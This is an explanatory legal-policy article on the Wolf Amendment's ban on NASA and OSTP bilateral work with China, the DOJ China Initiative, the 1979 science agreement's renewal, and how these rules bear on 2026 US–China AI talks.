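# The Wolf Amendment and the China Initiative as legal barriers to US–China scientific contact

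## What are the Wolf Amendment and the China Initiative?

The Wolf Amendment is a clause in annual US spending law. Congress first passed it in April 2011. The clause bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, from using federal money for bilateral activity with China unless they first certify an exception to Congress. Activity is bilateral if only US and Chinese parties take part, and multilateral if it includes institutions from at least one other country. The China Initiative was a US Department of Justice programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated purpose was to counter economic espionage, and it also led to criminal charges against university researchers who had left Chinese posts or funding off federal grant forms.

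The Wolf Amendment and the China Initiative both arose from the worry that China was acquiring American technology through its dealings with Americans, but they have little in common legally. The Wolf Amendment restricts what two agencies may spend on contact with China, whereas under the China Initiative the government prosecuted individuals.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | A House committee publishes the declassified Cox report on China's acquisition of US technology |
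| April 2011 | Congress passes the Wolf Amendment |
| November 2018 | Attorney General Jeff Sessions launches the China Initiative |
| February 2022 | The Justice Department ends the Initiative |
| August 2024 | The US–China Science and Technology Agreement, first signed in 1979, lapses |
| December 2024 | The two governments renew the agreement for five years with a narrower scope |
| By August 2026 | The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would extend the Wolf ban to all federal research funding |
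| September 2026 | The two governments agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents |

### A condition on one year's money

Congress funds most of the work of federal agencies one year at a time, and it can attach conditions to the money, called appropriations riders. A rider lapses with its spending bill unless Congress writes it into the next one. Legislators like riders because a president can veto one only by vetoing the whole bill, including the agency's budget.

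The first Wolf ban covered spending only up to September 30, 2011, the last day of the fiscal year, as China-US Focus, a website of commentary on relations between the two countries, pointed out at the time. But its author, Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that drafts the budgets of NASA and OSTP, so he was well placed to put it in again. After Wolf retired from Congress in 2014, the clause kept appearing in the annual bill for commerce, justice and science, according to the think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies). In July 2025 the Center for Space Policy and Strategy (2025) described it as still in place, and hotly debated, after nearly 15 years. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, a trade-press report on a think-tank event that year, found no evidence of a similar debate in Congress, where the leaders of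 the space committees in both chambers had supported the clause.

In practice, the yearly expiry has been a formality, but Congress can still reword the ban in any year's bill or drop it by leaving it out. Anyone who relies on its terms therefore has to read the current version.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the common rules for federal grants, proposed a new rule in 2026. Unlike the Wolf Amendment, it would be a regulation and would not expire with the fiscal year. According to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account of Washington Post reporting, the rule would in effect extend the Wolf ban to every federal agency and every federally funded scientist. As of August, it was due to take effect in December 2026.

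### From the Cox report to Frank Wolf

The suspicion that cooperation in space would help China's military is more than a decade older than Wolf's clause. In June 1998 the House of Representatives created a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether US policy on satellite exports had let missile technology pass to China. Rockets that launch satellites have much in common with ballistic missiles, so a question about commercial launches became one about weapons. The six-month inquiry soon went beyond satellites. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *China's Technology Acquisitions*, it also covered high-performance computers and nuclear weapons know-how, and produced 38 recommendations for Congress or the administration.

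The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved the report unanimously. The full text was classified Top Secret. On May 25, 1999, the committee released a public version in three volumes, which ran to nearly 900 pages according to the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*. The gravest allegation, listed first in the summary in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Nuclear Spying Allegations* (1999), was that China had stolen design information on American nuclear weapons through espionage.

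The 2011 clause resembles the Cox report, but how directly it derives from the report is uncertain, and the report is better treated as background than as the immediate cause. Wolf explained his reasons for the clause on May 11, 2011, at a hearing of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and the Cox report did not come up. The report's general argument, that Chinese space technology could not be separated from Chinese military power, did carry over.

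The immediate cause was the Obama administration's commitment to more cooperation with China in space. In his prepared remarks, *Wolf Statement at U.S.-China Commission Hearing*, Wolf (2011) objected first that the People's Liberation Army ran the Chinese space programme, so helping the programme meant helping the army. He also said that China's attempts to penetrate US agencies were the most aggressive of any foreign intelligence service, and that Chinese hackers had attacked the computers in his own office. He added that China's aerospace industry had supplied missile technology to Iran and North Korea for decades.

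Wolf then discussed human rights at length, covering jailed Catholic bishops, Tibetan prisoners of conscience, the persecution of Uyghurs and a Protestant house church in Beijing that he had visited shortly before the 2008 Olympics. He saw cooperation as a reward that China had not earned. He found it offensive that President Obama had given a state dinner for the Chinese leader Hu Jintao, and promised more cooperation in space, while the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo was in a Chinese prison.

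Observers have disagreed over which motive mattered more. Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and an opponent of the ban, followed the subcommittee's hearings and concluded that human rights mattered more. In *Getting China Right*, Kulacki (2011) called Wolf's concern for religious freedom "laudable" and the ban probably unconstitutional. In his own statement, Wolf gave the security argument at least equal weight. The law reflects both motives. To use the exception, NASA has to certify that a meeting will not harm US security or economic interests and that the Chinese officials involved have no direct part in human rights violations.

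### The launch of the China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on November 1, 2018, about a week before he left office. It was an order about which cases the Justice Department should look for and staff first under existing laws, and it required no vote in Congress.

The speech, which the University of Southern California has published as *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage* (Sessions, 2018), was mainly about companies. Sessions announced an indictment over stolen memory-chip secrets the same day and described a problem that was "increasing rapidly". From 2013 to 2016 the Justice Department had charged nobody with spying for China. Since the start of 2017 it had charged three people, and it was prosecuting five further cases of trade secret theft for the benefit of the Chinese government. Such low counts can mean that a crime is rare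 or that few investigators have been looking for it, and Sessions plainly took the second view.

He put John Demers, the head of the department's National Security Division, in charge of a group that included a senior FBI executive and five US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts. The group was to identify the most important trade theft cases, staff them adequately, and conclude them quickly. A fact sheet issued with the speech listed ten goals. In *The DOJ's New China Initiative Places Chinese Companies at Risk* (2018), a note to clients, the law firm Hughes Hubbard expected the first results in trade secrets, foreign corruption, controlled technology, hacking and covert influence campaigns.

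Universities had a small place in the plan. Sessions said that Chinese espionage now targeted "research labs and universities" as well as traditional targets in defence and intelligence, and he told the group to work on that too. He did not mention grant applications or undisclosed foreign appointments, which became the most disputed part of the programme. When the department retired the name in February 2022, *Discarding 'China Initiative' Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security* (Ambrose, 2022) reported that many of the Initiative's cases had been uncontroversial, and that the outcry concerned academics, few of whom were accused of theft or espionage.

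### Two kinds of barrier

The Wolf Amendment applies before any contact takes place, and NASA is responsible for complying with it. If NASA cannot certify an exception, it cannot fund the bilateral project. The China Initiative's disclosure cases instead put individual researchers at legal risk after the contact, often years later. Working with a Chinese university was generally lawful, but the alleged crime was what the researcher had told, or failed to tell, the American agency that funded the research.

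Either kind of barrier can have a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activity because they fear investigation or punishment. Vague rules alone can cause this. In Physics Today's *Ban on US–China space-program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* (2013), Kulacki said that much of space science was uncontroversial and would benefit both countries, but that people avoided it "because they are unclear on the ban's implications." Matt Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, said he was responding to complaints that China Initiative prosecutions had created a "chilling atmosphere" that damaged American research. These statements come from an opponent of the ban and an official explaining a change of policy. They show that people were concerned about a chilling effect, but not how large the effect was.

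### The official framework for joint science

While Congress and the Justice Department were raising these barriers, the United States had a standing agreement with China on scientific cooperation. President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement on January 31, 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. The agreement, which is not a treaty and needed no Senate vote, guides cooperation but does not require it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes it as an umbrella for an estimated 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements, in fields from agriculture to nuclear safety.

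The original agreement, reproduced in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979* (1979), names space as a field for cooperation and OSTP as the "Executive Agent" that coordinates the American side. Both provisions are hard to reconcile with the Wolf Amendment. In January 2011 John Holdren, the head of OSTP, signed a renewal with China's science minister. Three months later Congress forbade his office to spend money on bilateral work with China. The agreement provided no exemption from this ban, because its sixth article makes all activities subject to the laws of each country.

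The agreement came up for renewal again in August 2023, when Republicans in Congress objected that China had exploited it for military purposes. It was extended twice, for six months each time, and lapsed on August 27, 2024. On December 13, the two governments signed a protocol that renewed it for five years from the date it lapsed.

The revived agreement is narrower and deals with basic research. VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation* lists weather, oceanography and geology as its main fields, and tsunami warnings, influenza data, air quality and pest control among its practical uses. An American agency must submit a proposed joint project to the State Department, and then to a wider review led by the White House. New provisions cover data sharing and dispute settlement. Another new article, which the American side sought out of concern for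 its scholars in China, provides that neither country should arbitrarily detain researchers or stop them from leaving.

The 1979 US–China science and technology agreement committed both governments to encourage contacts between universities and other institutions, but the new one applies only to work between governments, leaving out universities and companies. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* explains that Washington had always seen the agreement as governing its own projects, while Beijing had seen it as support for scientific cooperation in general. It adds that the effect on private researchers was still unclear. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a commentary by a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, calls the omission a mistake because private participants are often more exposed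 than officials when relations worsen.

The renewed agreement also excludes artificial intelligence. US officials said that it leaves out "critical or emerging technologies", and ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* lists AI and quantum computing among them. The exclusion may be applied mainly through project reviews. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, which analyses the text the State Department published in April 2025, describes a mandatory review of each collaboration but only presumes that the review will screen for sensitive technologies. However it is applied, the exclusion only withholds official support. American researchers never needed permission under the agreement to talk to Chinese colleagues, and the narrower version does not make those conversations illegal.

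### Track 1 and Track 2

Diplomats sort such conversations by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. Track 2 talks are between private experts, such as academics or company researchers, who have no official authority and cannot commit their governments to anything.

The AI channel of September 2026 belongs to Track 1. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press that the two governments agreed to set up a way to communicate about AI-related incidents after a three-day summit in Washington between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. A workshop at which American and Chinese academics compare methods of testing AI models would be Track 2, even if both governments later read the results. The Wolf Amendment can apply to Track 1 talks if OSTP takes part. It does not cover private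 experts who pay their own way, but the China Initiative showed that a researcher's private ties to China can still draw prosecutors' attention when federal grants are involved.

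## What does the Wolf Amendment forbid, and what does it allow?

The current Wolf Amendment is section 526 of the spending act for fiscal year 2026. The full text appears in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). That fiscal year ended on September 30, before Congress had finished the next year's bills. A stopgap law is keeping agencies open through December 11. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that a senior senator expected another stopgap to follow. Stopgap laws normally keep the conditions attached to the previous year's funding, so section 526 should still apply.

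### The words of the ban

Section 526 bars NASA and OSTP from using the act's money to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" any policy, programme, order or contract for working "bilaterally in any way" with Chinese-owned companies or with China itself. Because the ban covers planning, NASA staff cannot spend their working hours drafting a bilateral programme in the hope that Congress will approve it later.

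NASA's *PRC FAQ for ROSES*, the agency's guidance for applicants to its annual call for research proposals, permits "general scientific discussions" with Chinese researchers because a conversation is not a policy, programme, order or contract. The participants must not discuss bilateral collaboration between NASA and Chinese institutions.

This part of the clause has hardly changed in 15 years. Wallace (2011), in *NASA Banned from Working in China*, quoted section 1340(a) of the 2011 act from an email to researchers on a NASA grant. The 2026 wording is the same, except that "Act" replaces "division" at the end. Congress has changed the list of bodies, however. Roll Call reported that the fiscal 2023 version also covered the National Space Council, a White House body that coordinates space policy, but the 2026 text does not name it. OSTP is still on the list, though the executive branch has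 disputed whether Congress can restrict the office's diplomacy.

Section 526 also bars using the act's money to host "official Chinese visitors" at any facility that NASA owns or uses. This part does not contain the word "bilateral," so on its face it bars such visits even when a third country takes part. The ban covers only officials. According to Physics Today, Wolf told NASA in 2013 that his clause did not apply to Chinese individuals outside government, after the agency's managers had wrongly turned six Chinese scientists away from a conference.

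A separate provision of the same act, section 532, requires NASA, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation to report quarterly to Congress on their employees' official travel to China. It does not forbid the travel, and it does not cover OSTP.

### Who counts as China

UC Riverside's *NASA Restrictions* points out that the clause does not define "China" or "Chinese-owned company". NASA wrote its own definition in a circular to its grant officers (NASA, 2012). It covers the People's Republic, any company the state owns, and any company incorporated under its laws. The circular treats Chinese universities as incorporated under those laws, which brings most Chinese scientists within the ban. NASA also counts Hong Kong and Macau as China, but not Taiwan.

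NASA's inclusion of universities is open to challenge. The law firm Ropes & Gray's commentary *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) notes that the statute's language does not directly support it. But Congress has kept renewing the clause since 2012 without narrowing NASA's reading, so a university would be unwise to rely on this objection.

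The restriction covers companies that are owned by the Chinese state or registered in China. Taken literally, that includes the Shanghai subsidiary of an American manufacturer but not a firm registered in Singapore with private Chinese owners.

It is harder to tell whether the clause covers joint-venture universities. In May 2026, the House Select Committee on China, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published a report on the clause titled *Research Security for America's Future in Space*. The report describes a 2024 paper on protecting aerial vehicles by researchers at the University of Illinois and the University of Nottingham Ningbo China. NASA had partly funded the work. The Ningbo university operates in China under Chinese law, but it is affiliated with a British university and no Chinese ministry runs it. The committee concluded that NASA's guidance did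 not settle the case.

### How certification works

Congress can lift the ban for a particular activity by passing a later law that specifically authorises it. NASA and OSTP can also use the exception in section 526, without waiting for a new law, by taking these steps:

1. The agency consults the FBI.
2. It certifies that the activity poses "no risk" of transferring to China, or to a Chinese-owned company, any technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security.
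3. It certifies that the activity will not involve knowing interactions with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.
4. At least 30 days before the activity, it sends the certification to the FBI and to the appropriations committees of both chambers, with the purpose, agenda, major participants, place and time.

The security test is hard to meet because almost every technical meeting carries some risk. The human rights test is easier because it depends on a US finding about a particular official. A meeting does not fail it just because a participant holds a senior post in the Chinese government.

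Under the text of the amendment, NASA or OSTP makes the certification and only has to consult the FBI. Accounts of the procedure often exaggerate the FBI's role. The House Select Committee on China describes the bureau as the body that certifies, and so does Wolf in a foreword to the report. The appropriations committees do not vote on a certification. The FBI and the committees still have influence, because an official who certified "no risk" against the FBI's advice would have to defend that decision to the legislators who write the agency's budget.

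Charles Bolden, then the head of NASA, used the exception in 2013 to meet Bai Chunli, the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in Beijing. A NASA spokesman told Physics Today that the agency had given Congress the 30 days' notice and made both certifications. The two men discussed only the restart of a joint activity that the Wolf Amendment had suspended, the coordination of Earth observation data to help with environmental decisions in the Himalayas.

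NASA told the select committee that it had made fewer than 50 such certifications, or about three a year since 2011. The committee compared this figure with hundreds of papers that acknowledged NASA support and seemed to have only American and Chinese authors, and inferred that much bilateral work had gone ahead uncertified. Some of it may have, but the count would also be low if NASA and its researchers mostly avoided bilateral projects. The publication search was also imprecise. It first returned more than 2,000 papers, some of which had only used NASA's open data.

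### How the ban reaches universities

NASA passes the restriction on to universities through its grants, although Section 526 does not mention them. Under the 2012 circular, grant officers had to require an assurance with every proposal and put a matching condition in every award. Recipients must put the same condition in their subawards, so it can bind a laboratory that has never dealt with NASA directly.

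Under the assurance in NASA's current grant manual, quoted by Ropes & Gray, a university that submits a proposal represents that it is not China or a Chinese-owned company and that it will not collaborate bilaterally with either. The exception is work for which NASA has sought a waiver and told the university so. A university cannot certify its own project, so it has to persuade NASA to begin the waiver process.

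The assurance applies even if each side pays its own costs and no money changes hands, because the clause restricts what NASA's money is used for, whoever receives it. Suppose an American astronomer analyses data with a colleague in Nanjing during hours that a NASA grant pays for. The colleague has a Chinese salary and receives nothing from the grant, but NASA has still paid for the American half of a bilateral project. NASA tells grantees that they may not spend grant money on "any part" of such a project.

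According to NASA, a scientist may hold a National Science Foundation grant for research with Chinese colleagues and a NASA grant at the same time, provided that the two projects share no NASA funds and the NASA project includes nobody from a Chinese institution. The assurance is worded more broadly. The "proposer", normally the university, promises not to collaborate with China, and the promise is not expressly limited to the proposed project. NASA's guidance rules out such a broad reading, but the assurance is the document that the university submits. Ropes & Gray warned in May 2026 that NASA and the Justice Department were interpreting the clause and the related certifications broadly.

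Penalties for violating the clause come from grant rules and laws against false statements, not from the clause itself. According to a NASA notice to grantees, reproduced in Case Western Reserve University's *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China*, the agency can refuse to cover the costs, end the award, or refer the recipient for suspension or debarment, which cut off federal awards. A false certification can also bring a civil claim for up to three times the government's loss. Prosecutors have also based criminal charges on the clause. The University of California's *Restrictions on Funding Activities with the People's Republic of China (PRC)* (2020) advised applicants for NASA funding to disclose all Chinese ties.

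The select committee's leading example of a false certification is a NASA award to Arizona State University, with Stanford as a partner. The committee says the universities repeatedly certified that the project involved no Chinese collaboration, but Arizona State then reported a 2024 paper with Chinese affiliations as a product of the award. A Stanford professor on the project also had not disclosed a position at a research centre that belongs to China's main nuclear weapons laboratory. NASA reviewed the award and found that the certifications appeared to be false. The committee asked the agency's inspector general to investigate.

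Some universities now screen their researchers before NASA does. George Mason University's *Frequently asked questions on NASA China PI and team member certification* (2025) describes a form with questions about Chinese ties. A "yes" answer leads to a discussion with administrators and, if necessary, the university's lawyers, but it does not automatically stop a proposal.

### Caltech's paired cases

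Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for NASA, so the clause affects its researchers more often than most. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* explains the rules through practical cases, several of them in contrasting pairs.

The Wolf Amendment restricts work with China and Chinese-owned companies but doesn't mention Chinese people, so what matters is a researcher's affiliation, not citizenship. A Chinese citizen employed by Caltech may join a NASA project, while an American citizen with a post at a Chinese state university is subject to the ban. The American has obligations to that university, which stands to gain from what he or she learns. To avoid this problem, Caltech forbids its staff to take posts at Chinese institutions, including roles that sound unpaid, such as science adviser.

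People with two employers are harder to classify. Under Caltech's guidance, a co-investigator with posts at a Chinese and a non-Chinese university may take part under the non-Chinese affiliation. But a visiting researcher at an American university who is also on the faculty of a Chinese university may not work on a NASA project or receive NASA money. Caltech does not explain the difference, which may depend on which employer counts as the home institution. The select committee also called dual affiliation ambiguous, after finding postdoctoral researchers at Texas A&M who had also listed Chinese institutions on their papers. Ropes & Gray pointed out that a paper can carry two affiliations because the author took a job in China after finishing the research.

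If a paper's authors work only in the United States and China, the paper is bilateral, and NASA funds may not pay for its publication. If one co-author is from an institution in a third country, the paper is multilateral, and Caltech's employees may write it as part of their official duties. Adding a second American university does not make a paper multilateral, however many Chinese institutions are involved.

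This rule is simple to apply, but it gives researchers a reason to add a token third party. The select committee cites a 2019 paper by researchers at the University of Houston and a Chinese defence radar laboratory. The paper acknowledged data from Japan's space agency, which appear to have been open to anyone, and the committee doubted that using them made the work multilateral. Under Caltech's test it was not multilateral, because no co-author came from a third country. Some universities are stricter. Columbia University's *U.S. Agency Specific Funding Restrictions* lists co-authorship with a researcher at a Chinese institution as bilateral and mentions no exception for third-country authors, so a scientist who followed it could turn down a paper that NASA would allow.

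The same logic applies to meetings. Caltech researchers may use NASA money to attend an international conference in China, but they may not discuss bilateral collaboration with the Chinese participants there. A JPL employee on such a trip may not add a talk at a Chinese university. Caltech may invite a speaker from a Chinese state laboratory to a conference that NASA partly funds, if the conference is multilateral and takes place away from NASA facilities and JPL. A separate meeting between that speaker and Caltech employees, with nobody from a third country present, is bilateral and not allowed. This restriction is stricter than NASA's own policy, which allows general scientific discussion.

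The table below lists smaller cases from guidance by Caltech, NASA and Case Western Reserve University. These cases apply to NASA-funded work.

| Matter | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Getting Chinese data | Using public data, or the archive of a multilateral group to which China belongs | Agreeing terms with a Chinese organisation for access, even orally |
| Sharing results | Posting them on a public web page | Sending NASA-funded data directly to a Chinese university |
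| Equipment | Buying standard commercial goods from China | Lending materials to Chinese scientists |
| Letters to Chinese agencies | Writing on behalf of an international working group, preferably on its letterhead | Writing to arrange a project between the two countries alone |

### NASA's 2025 restriction on Chinese nationals

In September 2025 NASA adopted a restriction that does depend on nationality. It began barring Chinese nationals with valid visas from its programmes, according to RTHK's *Nasa blocks Chinese citizens from space programmes* (2025). Bethany Stevens, NASA's press secretary, confirmed that the agency was limiting their "physical and cybersecurity access to our facilities, materials, and network". Until then, Chinese nationals could work as contractors or contribute to research as students, but they could not join the staff.

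The restriction goes well beyond the Wolf Amendment. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university who holds no post in China is not "China", a Chinese-owned company or an official visitor, so section 526 does not require NASA to exclude that student, though it does not prevent NASA from doing so. Stevens described the step as "internal action" to keep the agency's work secure, and an agency can generally decide who enters its buildings and uses its computers. NASA could therefore lift the restriction without Congress, or keep it even if Congress dropped the clause.

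NASA had taken a similar but milder step before. In 2013 a Chinese contractor from NASA's Langley Research Center was arrested as he tried to leave the country. His computer turned out to hold nothing sensitive, but Bolden, at Wolf's urging, stopped issuing new credentials to people from China and other designated countries while the agency reviewed its background checks.

The 2025 restriction has not changed the rule for grants. Stony Brook University's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) Research Security Guidance*, which covers requirements that took effect in August 2026, still states that Chinese citizenship does not by itself prevent someone from working on NASA-funded research. UMBC's *NASA Restrictions on Funding Activities with China* adds that NASA officers review Chinese nationals' participation before making an award. A Chinese student can thus be paid from a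 NASA grant on a university campus and still have no access to NASA's laboratories or network. Permission to work on the grant may be of little use if the project depends on either.

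## Does the ban reach White House officials who talk to China?

As written, the Wolf Amendment bars the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), as well as NASA, from bilateral work with China. But the executive branch has maintained since 2011 that Congress cannot stop the president from using OSTP officials as diplomats. The dispute began three weeks after the clause became law, and no court appears to have settled it.

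### The talks of May 2011

OSTP's director, John Holdren, co-chaired the commission that managed scientific cooperation under the 1979 agreement. Wolf complained that Holdren had spent 21 days in China on three trips in one year, and gave this as one of his reasons for writing the clause. It took effect on April 15, 2011.

Holdren went ahead with a series of meetings in Washington that May. Armstrong (2011) described them to Congress in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, written on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and gives opinions on spending law. On May 6 Holdren opened and closed the US–China Dialogue on Innovation Policy, where he met China's science minister. OSTP said one aim was to persuade China to drop procurement and intellectual property policies that discriminated against foreign companies. On May 8 OSTP gave a dinner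 for Chinese dignitaries. On May 9 and 10 Holdren spoke several times at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a much broader meeting that the secretaries of state and the treasury chaired for the American side.

OSTP said all of this cost it about $3,500, including the dinner and nine employees' working time. On May 11 Wolf asked GAO whether the office had broken the law.

### The Justice Department's opinion

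OSTP sought advice from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which tells federal agencies what the law allows them to do. OLC's written opinion, *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (2011), is dated September 19, four months after the talks, and confirms advice OLC had already given.

OLC argued that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to conduct diplomacy, including deciding when to negotiate, on what subjects and through whom. Congress can attach conditions to money, but it cannot use them to control what it could not control by direct order. Talks with Chinese officials about science policy are diplomacy, so Congress could not keep Holdren out of them by restricting his office's budget. OLC added that sending a distinguished scientist with a White House title was a way for the president to show that the subject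 mattered.

On this basis OLC cleared "most, if not all" of the activities OSTP had asked about. The cleared activities included both dialogues, meetings with Chinese experts about the nuclear accident then under way in Japan, and the supporting staff work, travel and translation. OLC also approved small gifts and meals for Chinese delegations. It allowed OSTP staff to support a working group of experts from American and Chinese companies and universities, as long as the group's advice served the official talks.

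OLC accepted that part of the clause was valid, because Congress could forbid OSTP to carry out an agreement once the diplomats had finished negotiating it. Suppose OSTP and China had agreed on energy-efficiency targets. Congress could refuse to pay for OSTP to attend a conference where American companies worked out how to meet them. But it could not stop OSTP from studying how well the agreement was working in order to prepare for the next round of talks.

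OLC also found that the clause did not cover some of OSTP's dealings with Chinese companies. OSTP sits on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. The committee sometimes requires a Chinese buyer to accept conditions in a written agreement. OLC reasoned that the clause applies only to cooperation and that imposing such conditions is regulation.

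### GAO's decision

In a decision issued on October 11, 2011, GAO read the clause as forbidding OSTP to use its budget to take part bilaterally "in any way" with China, and found that Holdren and his staff had plainly done so. OSTP did not deny it, and argued only that the ban was unconstitutional when applied to these talks.

GAO declined to consider that defence. It said that a law passed by both chambers and signed by the president is entitled to a heavy presumption of validity, and that only the courts can rule it invalid. GAO knew of no court that had reviewed the clause.

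GAO then found a second violation, of the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal officials to spend more than Congress has provided. Congress had provided nothing for bilateral activity with China, so spending any amount on it, even the cost of one dinner, violated the Act.

### Which argument is stronger?

GAO decided whether OSTP had done what the clause forbids, while OLC decided whether Congress could forbid it. The two opinions conflict only over whether OSTP could legally spend money on the talks. If OLC was right, the ban did not apply to them, so the money was available and OSTP did not violate the Antideficiency Act.

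OLC's case is strongest for negotiations. If Congress could decide which officials may speak to a foreign government, it could shape what the United States says. A defender of the clause could reply that it excluded only one small office from the talks and left the president free to send anyone from the State Department or the Treasury. OLC answered that the president also has the power to choose who represents the country.

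The legal support for that answer is weaker than the opinion's length suggests. Many of the authorities it cites are earlier OLC opinions or statements by presidents objecting to similar laws, so the executive branch was largely citing itself. The Supreme Court decisions it cites describe the president's leading role in foreign affairs in general terms, and none strikes down a spending condition like the Wolf Amendment.

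Congress also has a strong claim, because the Constitution gives it control of public money. Armstrong testified at a hearing on November 2, 2011, that federal courts had long accepted Congress's right to restrict how the executive uses that money (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Efforts to Transfer America's Leading Edge Science to China*, 2011). But GAO never explained why this right should prevail over the president's control of diplomacy. It presumed that the clause was valid, so it did not answer OLC's argument.

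OSTP could also have argued, without relying on the Constitution, that a single meeting fell outside the clause, just as NASA's guidance treats general scientific discussions. That argument would have been harder to make for the innovation dialogue, a standing forum that the two governments had set up in 2010. OSTP instead conceded that the clause covered its activities, which left it only the constitutional defence.

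### Why no court has decided

Nobody had an obvious reason to sue. OSTP did not need a court's permission because it was already acting on OLC's advice. Federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show an injury, and a private citizen would have struggled to show one from meetings that cost $3,500.

A criminal case was just as unlikely. The Antideficiency Act has criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations, but the Justice Department, which decides whether to bring charges, had told OSTP that the talks were lawful. Armstrong said that, as far as he knew, the department had never prosecuted anyone under the act.

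On October 31, two days before the hearing, OSTP filed the report that the act requires and stated in it that it disagreed with GAO. Armstrong accepted that this met the reporting requirement and said that any further response was up to Congress.

SpaceNews reported that Wolf had already asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren "to full account". Wolf also had a more practical means of pressure, since his subcommittee drafted OSTP's budget. OLC had assumed that Congress had given OSTP money for staff and travel, and did not claim that the president could make the office spend money it lacked. Physics Today reported that the talks might lead to a big cut in the office's funding.

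At the hearing, Holdren said that as a scientist he could not debate constitutional law, but that OLC's opinion bound him. He also defended the talks, saying that China had agreed to roll back some of the policies that shut out American products and that he was eager to continue. Dana Rohrabacher, the California Republican chairing the hearing, pointed out that President Obama had signed the clause without objecting to it. Armstrong confirmed that Obama's signing statement did not mention the clause, but he would not infer that Obama had accepted it.

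The senior Democrat present, Russ Carnahan of Missouri, supported scientific cooperation with China but said the administration should comply with spending laws even if it disagreed with them. Charles Bolden testified that his agency, NASA, had complied by immediately suspending its agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and cancelling all bilateral visits.

### What certification changed

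The 2011 clause contained no certification procedure, so OSTP could stay away from the talks, wait for Congress to pass a law authorising them, or rely on the president's constitutional powers. Congress had added certification as a fourth option by 2013, when Bolden used it for his meeting in Beijing. OSTP can use it too.

It is unclear whether OSTP has ever used the certification process. In 2026, the House Select Committee on China published a figure of fewer than 50 certifications, but it covers only NASA. If OSTP follows OLC's reasoning, it has little reason to certify a diplomatic meeting. Certifying would require giving Congress the details 30 days ahead, although OLC had said that the president decides the timing and scope of negotiations. OSTP could still certify voluntarily to avoid another fight with the legislators who fund it.

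### OSTP's position in AI talks

Both the ban and the exception in section 526 still cover OSTP (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The ban's wording has hardly changed since 2011, so OLC's reasoning would apply equally well to the current version. Congress has kept OSTP in the clause despite OLC's opinion, and the executive branch can keep treating part of the clause as void.

The sums involved in 2011 were small, but whether the ban covers OSTP matters for AI because the office advises the president on AI policy. The table applies the clause's text and OLC's reasoning to work that OSTP staff might do.

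| Work by OSTP staff | Under the text of section 526 | Under OLC's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Joining AI talks between the two governments | Needs certification | Allowed as diplomacy |
| Preparing papers and travel for those talks | Needs certification | Allowed if the talks require it |
| Discussing an AI incident with Chinese officials | Needs certification | Allowed as diplomacy |
| Running joint tests of AI models with a Chinese government laboratory | Needs certification | Probably still barred without certification, because it carries out an agreement |
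| Attending an AI meeting that includes a third country | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reviewing a Chinese purchase of an American AI company | Allowed as regulation | Allowed as regulation |

Much of this work would be hard to certify. For example, OSTP would struggle to certify that a discussion of how to test advanced models posed "no risk". Certification is even less suited to a channel for urgent warnings, because it requires 30 days' notice and accidents can't be predicted. OSTP might certify the channel once, in advance, but the law requires it to give the timing and agenda of each activity. OLC's reasoning fits such a channel better, since OLC treated talks about the Japanese nuclear accident as ordinary diplomacy.

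The president can avoid the ban by sending officials from other agencies, because Section 526 restricts only NASA and OSTP. The State Department and the Treasury are free to talk to China about AI, and so are several bodies funded by the same act. The Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* lists the National Science Foundation and the Office of the US Trade Representative among those it funds. The act also funds the Commerce Department, whose National Institute of Standards and Technology works on methods for testing AI.

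The government has so far given economic officials the leading role. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the September 2026 talks that prepared the AI channel, and *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part. Neither official had to certify anything. Similarly, in 2011 GAO objected only to OSTP's participation in a dialogue that the Treasury and State Departments had convened.

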